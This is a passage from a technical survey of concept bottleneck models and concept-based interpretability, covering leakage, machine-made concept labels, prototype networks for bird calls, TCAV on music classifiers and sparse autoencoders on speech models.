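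A model that relies on a small area may still rely on the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. The model often predicted body concepts from the head. Training on labels for individual pictures raised the body figure to 46%, so the kind of label matters as well as the number of labels.

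Concept embedding models also relied partly on vectors that a user doesn't see. One trained on species-wide labels predicted the species with 76.9% accuracy, but a classifier given only its concept scores reached 69.7%. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, so a person reading the scores would have little idea why the prediction had changed.

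### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the lead researcher on concept embedding models, replies to such criticism in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). He argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the information that the concepts lack and leaves each concept in a separate part of the model, where a user can correct it.

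His main example is a bird model with labels for 22 concepts and 500 extra units that have no assigned meaning. Training also penalises the model for classification errors it makes when all its concepts have their true values, which encourages it to use the concepts correctly. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same concepts. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well, and the leaky model also gained more accuracy from corrections to its concepts.

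To see whether the models used the concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models had 4.3 of the five in common. Two runs of the independent CBM shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the extra penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. He accepts that some leaky models barely respond to corrections without this kind of training.

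This is good evidence that leakage needn't prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence that the explanation remains faithful. A user can work out the independent CBM's prediction from its 22 concept scores, while the leaky model's prediction also depends on 500 unnamed units. Concept accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful either. If every bird of a species has the same labels, a model can score well by recognising the species, as the audit found.

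The two papers disagree less than readers might expect from their titles. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find out where a model's accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts for it. They didn't test corrections, and their results come from one dataset. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, the model keeps the extra information in separate units, which is easier to defend than letting a score called "red wing" depend on the shape of the head.

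The extra units have another drawback when there are few training examples. In the linear bound, the model needs fewer examples partly because it predicts the label from only a few numbers, and 500 more give it many more weights to fit. Leakage can recover the accuracy lost through missing concepts if there are enough examples to train the extra units, but with very few examples it may bring back the overfitting the bottleneck was meant to prevent.

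### Tests beyond images

Almost all of these experiments used images. The exceptions are three artificial tasks with short lists of numbers as inputs, on which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested concept embedding models in 2022. They studied the effect of incomplete concepts and complicated relationships between concepts and labels, not the effect of having few training cases. Concept embeddings beat ordinary CBMs by up to 45 percentage points.

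In one of these tasks, the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the label completely, but a CBM that adds up a weighted score for each concept can't represent this rule. The same difficulty could arise with medical records if two symptoms each suggest a disease on their own but suggest a different one together. A more flexible final step could learn the combination, but it would have more weights to fit and might need data from more patients.

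The linear bound doesn't depend on the type of input. For sound or heart traces, it implies that concepts the signal closely determines, such as pitch or heart rate, are better choices than concepts the signal only weakly indicates, such as how much pain a patient feels.

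## Pretrained models as a substitute for concept labels

Because a small clinic or archive may have nobody who can label concepts, many researchers use pretrained models to choose the concepts and label the data. This makes bottleneck models possible for almost any collection of photographs, but the labels are often wrong, and a bottleneck model trained on them can still predict the class accurately.

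### The label-free pipeline

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build a bottleneck from class labels alone. Their method starts from a frozen backbone, a trained network whose weights stay fixed, and has four steps:

1. Propose concepts. GPT-3, a language model, receives each class name and lists the features that matter most for recognising the class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or that hardly match any training picture.
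2. Score the pictures. CLIP turns each picture $x_i$ and each concept phrase $t_j$ into a vector. The product of the two, $P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$, is high when the phrase fits the picture.
3. Train a concept layer. This linear layer turns the backbone's activations into one score per concept, and training makes each score rise and fall with CLIP's across the training pictures.
4. Predict the label. A second linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 per class, few enough for a person to read.

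For each concept, the third step compares the layer's scores for all training pictures, $q_j$, with CLIP's scores, $P_j$. It rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written $\bar q_j$ and $\bar P_j$, and maximises

$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3} \rVert\, \lVert \bar P_j^{\,3} \rVert}$$

Cubing each number gives the highest-scoring pictures more influence. After training, the method drops every concept whose similarity on held-out pictures is below 0.45. This checks only that the layer agrees with CLIP, so a layer that perfectly copies CLIP's mistakes will pass.

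The resulting model was 74.3% accurate on the CUB bird dataset, compared with 76.7% for a standard network, and 72.0% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1%. But the backbone used for CUB had already been trained on that dataset, and CUB, the smallest of the five datasets Oikarinen and colleagues tested, still had 5,900 training images. They warn that the method is less suitable for small datasets that need expert knowledge.

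### Results with one picture per class

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, an early method of the same kind that did well with very few training pictures. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into short concepts. LaBo then selects concepts that fit the pictures of only a few classes and together cover varied information. It uses CLIP's scores directly instead of training a concept layer. The weight between a concept and a class starts high if GPT-3 proposed the concept for that class, so the classifier starts training with a rough description of each class.

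The table compares the average results of LaBo and a plain probe on CLIP's activations across 11 image datasets, which include birds, textures, skin tumours and satellite photographs.

| Training pictures per class | LaBo | Plain probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar later found the same pattern. Much of LaBo's advantage with one picture probably comes from the class names, which GPT-3 received and the probe didn't. A fairer comparison would start the probe's weights from CLIP's vectors for the class names. The table is good evidence that knowledge from pretrained models can replace some training pictures, but it doesn't show that the concept scores are correct.

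### How often the machine-made labels are right

To check the labels, researchers need datasets in which people have already labelled the concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) used CUB, the CelebA portraits and Shapes3d, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. They gave the pretrained models the list of concepts that people had used, so the models only had to identify which concepts each picture showed. Besides CLIP, they tested Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase, and a version of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

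The first number in each cell of the table is precision, the share of concepts the model marked as present that really are present. The second is recall, the share of concepts really present that the model marked.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

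One model labelled the birds well, and the others had mixed results. The labels for Shapes3d were very poor, although its concepts are colours, shapes and similar properties that must have appeared many times in the models' training data. About 14% of the concept values in Shapes3d are positive, so marking concepts at random would give a precision of about 14%, and LLaVA did no better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed because the artificial scenes look unlike their training images. If so, both the concepts and the look of the data must be familiar to the model. The models were also fairly small, so newer and larger ones may do better.

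Bottlenecks trained on these labels still predicted the class well. On Shapes3d, where the task is to detect whether an image contains a red pill-shaped object, the label-free model reached an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the true concept labels. The label-free model must have used information other than accurate concepts, which suggests leakage.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by asking how well concepts that should be of little use predict the label. They order the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first $\ell$ concepts in this order, they train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's predicted values. With $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{pred}}$ for the F1 scores of these classifiers, the measure is

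$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\left(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\ 0\right), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_\ell^{\text{true}}$$

The leakage score is 0 if the predicted concepts never reveal more about the label than the true ones, and at most 1. The journal version of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) explains that mistakes count as leakage only if they make the label systematically easier to predict across the whole dataset, so a single lucky mistake doesn't count.

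On Shapes3d, leakage was 0.64 for the label-free model and 0.81 for LaBo, against 0.18 for the ordinary CBM, which was trained on true labels. On CelebA, where the task is to predict the person's gender, leakage ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for the machine-labelled models and was 0.41 for the ordinary CBM. On CUB, however, leakage was 0.01 or 0.02 for the machine-labelled models and 0.10 for the ordinary CBM.

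The low leakage scores on CUB may partly reflect how people labelled the birds. If all birds of a species share the same true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' version of the dataset, predicted concepts can hardly reveal more about the species than the true ones do. A low score can also mean that a model learned little. The bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored only 0.06 for leakage on Shapes3d, but its class predictions were close to guessing.

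### Concepts learned on data unlike the task's

Another way to avoid labelling the task's data is to learn concepts from a dataset that already has labels, such as Broden, and apply them to the task. A concept means the same thing in both datasets, but its examples may look different. For example, stripes on fabric may produce different activations from stripes on a bird.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a known result about learning from one dataset and predicting on another:

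$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{other}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $J$ is the average error of the concept scores on each collection, $d$ measures how different the collections are, and $\Omega$ accounts for limited samples. Finally, $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both collections. It should be small if the concept means the same thing in both.

To estimate $d$, they train a classifier to tell activations from the two collections apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes, in which case the bound allows any error.

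This test needs no concept labels for the task's data, which makes it attractive for small datasets. Across four versions of an artificial image dataset, the estimates of $d$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. However, $\epsilon$ must come from held-out cases, as when fitting a CAV to few examples, and $\Omega$ grows as the sample size falls.

The artificial dataset, Elements, contains pictures of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task has 36 classes. Because the correct concepts are known, Schmalwasser and colleagues could test each set of concept scores with two final classifiers. One learned from the data to predict the class from the scores, and the other used a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever each score measures the concept it is named after.

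| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True labels, task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task's own pictures, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task's own pictures, CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task's own pictures, DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
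| Task's own pictures, Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other patterns, so an analyst who checked them only there would have noticed no problem. The learned classifier also hid the problem, because it could still use scores that no longer matched their names. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so the fixed rule got almost no useful information from the scores based on Grounding DINO. Their 85% concept accuracy is misleadingly high because each object has only three of the properties, so a model can often be right by marking a concept as absent.

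The third row shows that wrong labels aren't always harmful. For the standard ways of fitting the concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors leave it unchanged on average if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\right] = 0$$

where $\tilde c$ is the machine-made label, $c^*$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activation. Random errors satisfy this condition and cancel out over many pictures. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, however, the error goes with a pattern in the activations, and the concept layer learns to detect water.

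Small datasets weaken this reassurance. With 80 cases, random errors would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.09 with an activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured averages between 0.14 and 0.16 for the three pretrained labellers on Elements, so 80 cases would make it hard to distinguish systematic errors from random ones. The correlation is also not a safe way to choose a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, but its concepts did worst under the fixed rule (though its bottleneck also used a different training method).

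### When the concept names make no difference

In the label-free pipeline, one linear layer computes the concept scores and another computes the class. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_F W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that a concept bottleneck model can behave just like a plain probe, whatever its concepts are called. When they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with terms from Roman law, the models were still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

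Schmalwasser and colleagues similarly found that bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Both experiments used large datasets, so they don't show whether random directions would also explain the advantage of concepts when there are few training images.

A short list of concepts would restrict a linear model more than the 2,500 random strings that Tapli and colleagues used, but the concept names could still be wrong.

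Their remedy is to compute the concept scores with two layers and a ReLU between them, so that the model no longer reduces to a single linear step. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, so the names mattered more than before. With relevant concepts, the new model was 82.3% accurate, or 85.5% if it was also trained to imitate a plain probe, which is still about six points below the probe's own 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues add that their model still needs testing for leakage.

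They also propose a way to reject a poor list of concepts before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores from an image-text model, convert those scores into shares that add up to one, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} c'_j \log c'_j$$

The value is low if a few concepts stand out and 4.61 if all 100 have equal shares. On ImageNet100, it was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law concepts. On CUB, the difference was much smaller: 4.31 for attributes chosen by people and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The test needs no labels, but it depends on the image-text model, which may simply be worse at recognising details of birds.

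### A few hundred expert labels

Part of the team that found the labelling errors has proposed a compromise. VH-CBM, introduced by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, uses the activations of a pretrained model but takes the concept labels from experts, who label only a small part of the dataset. A Gaussian process then spreads these labels to the other pictures. It predicts a concept for a new picture mainly from labelled pictures with similar activations, and it also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In its simplest form, the similarity between two activations $z$ and $z'$ is

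$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the influence of a labelled picture fades with distance. Each concept has its own Gaussian process, and a linear layer predicts the class from the results. The experts begin with 40 pictures, and the program then asks about the concepts it is least certain of, until 340 pictures have labels.

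The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for the concepts, where 0.5 is guessing. Derma contains about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions. The third column gives the score of the best of three models trained on machine-made labels. The next two columns give the scores of an ordinary CBM and of VH-CBM with CLIP, both using the same 340 expert-labelled pictures.

| Collection | Share labelled by experts | Best machine-labelled model | CBM, 340 pictures | VH-CBM, 340 pictures | CBM, all pictures |
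|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

(The group's 2025 paper gives 0.31 instead of 0.72 for the label-free model and LaBo on Shapes3d. A value that far below guessing is implausible for these models, so the later figures are probably the better ones.)

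On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary CBM learned the concepts better from 340 expert-labelled images than the other models did from machine-made labels for the whole training set. The exception was CUB, where Grounding DINO's labels were accurate. Machine-made labels for the skin lesions were barely better than guessing. These results are strong evidence for asking experts for labels first when the data are unusual.

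The Gaussian process adds less. With CLIP's activations, VH-CBM identified concepts more accurately than a linear probe trained on expert labels. With activations from DINOv3, an image model used here without text, the probe did about as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. But VH-CBM's probabilities were more reliable, which helps a doctor decide which concept values to check.

Debole and colleagues describe the labelling effort as "as little as 1% of the data", but the number of pictures matters more than the percentage, because 1% of 60 patients is less than one person. The final layer learned from the class labels of the whole training set, about 7,000 pictures for Derma, so the experiment tested a shortage of concept labels rather than of cases.

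### Taking the concepts from the data

A team can also avoid the mismatch between concept data and task data by finding the concepts in the task's own data. DCBM, published in 2025, cuts concepts out of the dataset's images. Tapli and colleagues argue that methods which take concepts from visual content miss concepts that aren't visible parts, such as context or the relation between two objects. Another approach builds the bottleneck from mechanistic explanations, which describe features inside a trained network. It uses about 1,000 annotated samples per concept, more than a clinic with 80 recordings has.

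*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed candidate concepts, which are the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the activations of a frozen backbone. It also trains an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, on the same backbone. The bottleneck begins empty and gains one feature per round, chosen to explain the teacher's predictions that the bottleneck does not yet reproduce.

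In each round, the method finds the inputs on which the two models differ most and the parts of those inputs that only the teacher uses. Features that are active there become candidates. If $R$ holds the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen features can't yet explain, and $c_j$ holds the values of candidate $j$ on all inputs, the candidate's score is

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert + \epsilon}$$

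where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The method adds the candidate with the highest score and repeats the process until the bottleneck comes close enough to the teacher or stops improving. It then trains the final classifier on randomly chosen lengths of the list, sometimes only the first three features and sometimes all of them. The classifier can therefore stop early on an easy input and use more features on a hard one.

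Naming comes last, when only a few dozen features remain. A program can test a proposed name by editing a picture, for example changing an object's colour but not its shape, and checking whether the feature responds. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to review the names, which is feasible for this many features but not for thousands.

They tested the method on six image datasets, from dog breeds to skin lesions, and two text datasets (news articles and medical texts). They report accuracy close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no concept labels. But the method could select the wrong features on a small dataset. With 80 cases and thousands of candidate features, some will match the unexplained part of the teacher's predictions by chance, and the teacher may have learned the wrong pattern.

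### What another kind of data needs

The first requirement is a backbone whose activations already separate what matters for the task. Tapli and colleagues combined four image backbones with four image-text models on ImageNet100. When CLIP supplied the concept scores, accuracy ranged from 89.2% with the weakest backbone to 95.8% with the strongest. Changing the image-text model usually made less difference, and the plain probe was slightly more accurate than the bottleneck in every combination. AnyBottle also needs a good backbone because its SAE can only find features that the activations contain.

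The label-free pipeline also needs a model that links the signal to language, as CLIP does for photographs. Audio-language models could do this for sound, and language models can label text directly. A time-series foundation model may provide a backbone but no link to words. VH-CBM (with DINOv3) and AnyBottle can learn or select concepts without such a link, but people then have to label examples or name the features.

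A pretrained model that links data to language can still mislabel concepts in a particular dataset, as happened with the simple colours and shapes in Shapes3d. A team can check for this by comparing the model's labels with an expert's on a sample of cases. With 50 cases in which the concept is present, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a model that misses most of them. For a rare concept, finding those 50 cases may be the hardest part.

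## Concepts and prototypes in audio and music models

Many audio classifiers are image networks applied to spectrograms, so concept and prototype methods built for photographs often run on sound with few changes. A linear classifier trained on an audio model's activations can show that the model encodes a concept, but not that the concept affects its predictions. To show that, researchers have to change the concept and observe the output, or calculate the effect of a small change. Even a concept that affects predictions may mean nothing to listeners, and only tests with people can show whether they understand it.

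### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Sounds add together, so even a single point in a spectrogram can be a mixture, whereas most pixels in a photograph belong to one thing because a near object usually hides whatever is behind it.

Image networks tend to respond to a shape in the same way wherever it appears. This suits photographs, where a beak can be recognized in any position. In a spectrogram, it suits shifts in time better than shifts in pitch, because a shape higher up has a higher pitch and may be a different call. A single note also usually has energy at several frequencies at once, so a small patch may contain only part of it.

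Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, point out that some audio concepts are patterns of rhythm or timbre, such as a percussive attack, rather than objects, and that people can't easily infer these patterns from a highlighted region of a spectrogram. Most people would need to hear the sound. Software can turn a spectrogram patch back into audio, but the listener then also hears everything else in the patch.

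### Prototypes of bird calls

Earlier prototype networks for sound mostly compared whole clips. One of them, APNet, classified speech, music and environmental sounds about as accurately as ordinary networks. But a whole clip is a poor prototype for a forest recording, because a listener can't tell which of several birds it represents. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapted ProtoPNet, which compares patches, to recognise birds by their sounds.

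Their model takes the spectrogram of a five-second clip as input. Like ProtoPNet, it scores each prototype by its best-matching patch, but it uses cosine similarity instead of distance.

Several birds may sing in one clip, so the model calculates a separate probability for each species. It calculates this from a weighted sum of the clip's similarities to that species' prototypes, plus a constant. The constant is −2 at the start of training, so a clip with no similarity to any of the prototypes would get a probability of about 12% at that point. The weights can't be negative, so more similarity to a prototype never lowers the probability.

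The training data contain more than 6,800 hours of recordings of 9,734 species, and Heinrich and colleagues used at most 500 recordings per species. They trained ConvNeXt, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise the birds, then froze it and replaced its final layer with prototypes. The table gives average results on seven collections of field recordings and includes Perch, a leading bird-sound classifier at the time. Mean average precision measures how well a model ranks clips that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species.

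| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Mean average precision | Top-ranked species present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AudioProtoPNet, five prototypes per species | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt with its ordinary final layer | 0.84 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Perch | 0.84 | 0.36 | 61% |

The prototypes didn't reduce accuracy, but they may not be the reason for the improvement. ConvNeXt's ordinary final layer averages the activations over the whole clip, which can weaken the signal from a short call. A prototype responds to the best-matching patch instead. Heinrich and colleagues mention this difference as a possible explanation. A classifier that kept the separate patches but had no prototypes would help test it.

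Five prototypes per species did as well as ten or twenty on average, and a single prototype did only slightly worse. Heinrich and colleagues compared the prototypes for two species, the mountain chickadee and the yellow-rumped warbler, with published descriptions of the birds' calls. Several matched a known song or call. But one warbler prototype mainly represented background noise, two others both represented the warbler's song, and one chickadee prototype responded to three different kinds of vocalisation. No prototype represented either species' alarm call, so the model probably wouldn't recognise those calls.

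AudioProtoPNet also leaves out ProtoPNet's projection step, so its prototypes never become pieces of real recordings. To explain a prototype, it shows the five training clips with the closest matches, which can come from other species. For one warbler prototype, two of the five clips came from other species, only one of which has a very similar call. Heinrich and colleagues suspect the other clip was mislabelled.

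The similarity scores enter the prediction directly, so the model uses its prototypes. The check of two species is much weaker evidence that people would understand the prototypes, because the researchers did it themselves and didn't report a listening test. They also didn't train the model on smaller samples. With only 20 recordings of a species, rare calls would be even more likely to be missing.

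### Musical concepts in a composer classifier

*Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) applied TCAV to a network that identifies the composer of a piano excerpt. The network's input is a piano roll, a grid of 88 keys by 400 time steps that shows when each note sounds. The notes are already separate, which avoids much of the difficulty with overlapping sounds. The network was trained on 462 pieces by 13 composers and was 93% accurate on excerpts from 205 other pieces.

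Foscarin and colleagues built three concept sets of 30 excerpts each:

- Alberti bass, an accompaniment in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another. A semi-professional pianist composed the excerpts and varied the key, tempo and melody.
- Difficult music. The excerpts came from pieces by several composers that a music publisher rates as hard to play.
- Contrapuntal texture, in which several independent melodies sound together. The excerpts came from Bach fugues that the network hadn't seen during training.

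They repeated the test with ten sets of random excerpts. Alberti bass tended to raise the model's scores for Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven, as a musicologist would expect, but also for Bach and Brahms. Difficulty raised the scores for Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin and Rachmaninoff and lowered those for Bach, Haydn and Mozart. Contrapuntal texture raised the scores for Bach and Mozart.

TCAV measures how the model's output responds to a direction in its activations, so these results are about what the model uses. It is less certain that the directions represent the named concepts. The classifiers that separated concept excerpts from random ones were more than 90% accurate, but they could have relied on differences other than the concept. Foscarin and colleagues note that the Alberti bass excerpts all have fairly simple harmony. These excerpts also came from one pianist, while the random ones came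 from a collection of concert works, so the Alberti bass direction may partly represent the source of the excerpts.

A more serious problem with the contrapuntal set is that every example is by Bach. A vector for Bach's general style would also raise the score for Bach, so this result can't show that the network recognises counterpoint. Fugues by other composers would help to separate counterpoint from Bach's style.

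Foscarin and colleagues also extracted concepts without labels, by factorising the network's activations, which means approximating them as combinations of a few recurring patterns. When the network had to distinguish two composers, three to five patterns were enough to reproduce its predictions as closely as the method could. One pattern that favoured Chopin over Bach consisted of fast upward or downward movements in thirds, sixths or octaves. Other patterns were hard to name, and the method sometimes combined two musical ideas in one pattern or split one idea between two.

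### The singer's gender and language

Pretrained music models can also encode attributes that shouldn't affect how they represent genre. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) examined four such models for links between a song's genre and the singer's gender or language, using songs from a pool of about 22,000 thirty-second previews. To keep genre from influencing a concept's CAV, they used equal numbers of songs with and without the concept in each genre. They fitted 500 CAVs per concept, each on a different balanced sample of 25% of the training songs.

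The models have no genre output, so Gebhardt and colleagues couldn't calculate an ordinary TCAV score. Instead, they measured the share of a genre's $N$ test songs that fall on the concept's side of the boundary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\,\left|\{i : v_C \cdot x_i + b > 0\}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's activation for song $i$, and $b$ sets the position of the boundary. This score shows what the model encodes but not what a genre classifier built on it would use.

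If half of a genre's test songs have female vocals, a perfect classifier scores exactly 0.5. Only mistakes can move the score away from 0.5, so a classifier with accuracy $a$ in that genre must satisfy

$$|\text{score} - 0.5| \le 1 - a$$

At 95% accuracy, for example, the score must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, but at 70% it can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A low score for metal therefore means that the classifier often mistakes female metal singers for men and makes the opposite mistake less often.

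For MERT, a model trained on music, the female-vocals score was well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul. The score for classical music was also low in MERT but above 0.5 in the other three models. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, detected Portuguese almost perfectly, so its scores for that language were close to 0.5 in most genres.

MuQ-MuLan, which learned from text as well as music, had more extreme scores than MuQ, the related model without text training. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that text strengthens cultural associations between genre and gender. But MuQ-MuLan was also the only model whose classifiers for female vocals were less than 80% accurate on average, which could also make extreme scores more likely. The 500 CAVs don't settle which explanation is right, because Gebhardt and colleagues trained them on overlapping sets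 of songs and tested them all on the same songs.

They also tried to reduce the bias by ranking hip-hop songs with a CAV for hip-hop in MuQ-MuLan, then gradually mixing in the CAV for female vocals. The share of male singers in the top half of a gender-balanced list fell almost linearly. This shows that the vector can change a ranking, but not that an existing recommendation system relies on the singer's gender.

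### Synthetic examples of musical concepts

Gebhardt and colleagues had information about each singer, but most musical concepts lack such labels. MusicCaps, a collection of 5,521 music clips with descriptions by people, has many rare or unclear tags. Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026), in *ConceptCaps*, therefore used it to generate a new collection in four steps:

1. Select 1,890 of the clearest descriptions and organise the tags into a list of 200 attributes, such as instruments, genres, moods and tempos.
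2. Train a small generative network to learn which attributes occur together and to propose new combinations.
3. Use a language model, further trained on MusicCaps descriptions, to write a description of each combination.
4. Give the description to MusicGen, a music generator, to produce a 30-second clip.

This produced 21,433 labelled clips, far more than the 30 per concept in the composer study. However, the labels record the requested attributes, which may not match the sound that MusicGen produced. The mismatch is clearest for vocal attributes, because the clips contain no singing. A CAV for "female vocals" fitted to these clips could only represent whatever else MusicGen tends to produce when a description mentions female vocals.

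The method also keeps many of the associations found in real music. Sienkiewicz and colleagues designed it to avoid contradictory combinations such as "quiet death metal". But such examples could help an analyst separate quietness from genre. If acoustic guitars mostly appear in country and folk, a CAV for "acoustic guitar" may partly represent those genres, as the CAV for "red" partly represented triangles in the experiment by Nicolson and colleagues.

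To test their collection, Sienkiewicz and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for a genre classifier trained on real recordings. Acoustic guitar scored about 0.9 for country, and slow tempo about 0.8 for classical. These results are plausible, but a CAV that confused acoustic guitar with country would also give country a high score. The synthetic clips may also produce different activations from real recordings of the same instrument. A few dozen real recordings, including some with unusual combinations of concept and genre, would be a better test.

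### Features inside speech models

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Each SAE has 6,144 features, with about 50 active at any moment, and was trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They cite only one earlier use of SAEs on audio, which was to look for concepts in music generators.

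An SAE can find different features if its training starts from different random values. Aparin and colleagues therefore trained the HuBERT SAEs twice and checked which features reappeared. They counted two features as a match if both were active in more than half of the moments when at least one was. The table gives the share of features with a match, calculated from the counts they reported.

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
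|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Aparin and colleagues report that over half of the features are stable, but this holds only for speech in the later layers and for music in layer 10. Features that rarely respond to a type of sound are unlikely to be matched, which may explain part of the difference between the columns. HuBERT and Whisper shared at most 3% of their features, so a list of concepts from one model is of little use for describing the other.

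A small number of features often contain most of the information about a property. For simple tasks such as telling men's voices from women's, 10 to 150 features were enough for a classifier to do nearly as well as with all of them. Removing the information completely required removing around 2,000 features, because other features also contain much of it.

In a more detailed test, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. Removing the 1,152 features that best identified the letter "A", or 19% of the total, made it almost unrecognisable to a classifier. The other vowels remained recognisable until the researchers removed more than 27% of the features. The model's information about "A" is therefore partly separate from its information about other vowels, but spread over many features. They compare this with work on text models in which removing a few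 dozen features erased a concept such as gender.

These tests show what the activations contain. To test what Whisper uses, Aparin and colleagues changed its features. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, which can lead it to transcribe words nobody said. The researchers selected the 100 features that best predicted this mistake and shifted each one in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech recordings in which Whisper detected speech fell from 37% to 11% on average.

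A stronger push harmed transcription more. At the strength that gave this result, the error rate for transcribing real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5% of words. At three times that strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the error rate reached 98.4%. A simpler method without an SAE reduced false detections to 22%, with a transcription error rate of 5.3%. The features clearly affect Whisper's decision, but the test changed all 100 at once, so it doesn't show what any one of them means.

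### Descriptions for individual neurons

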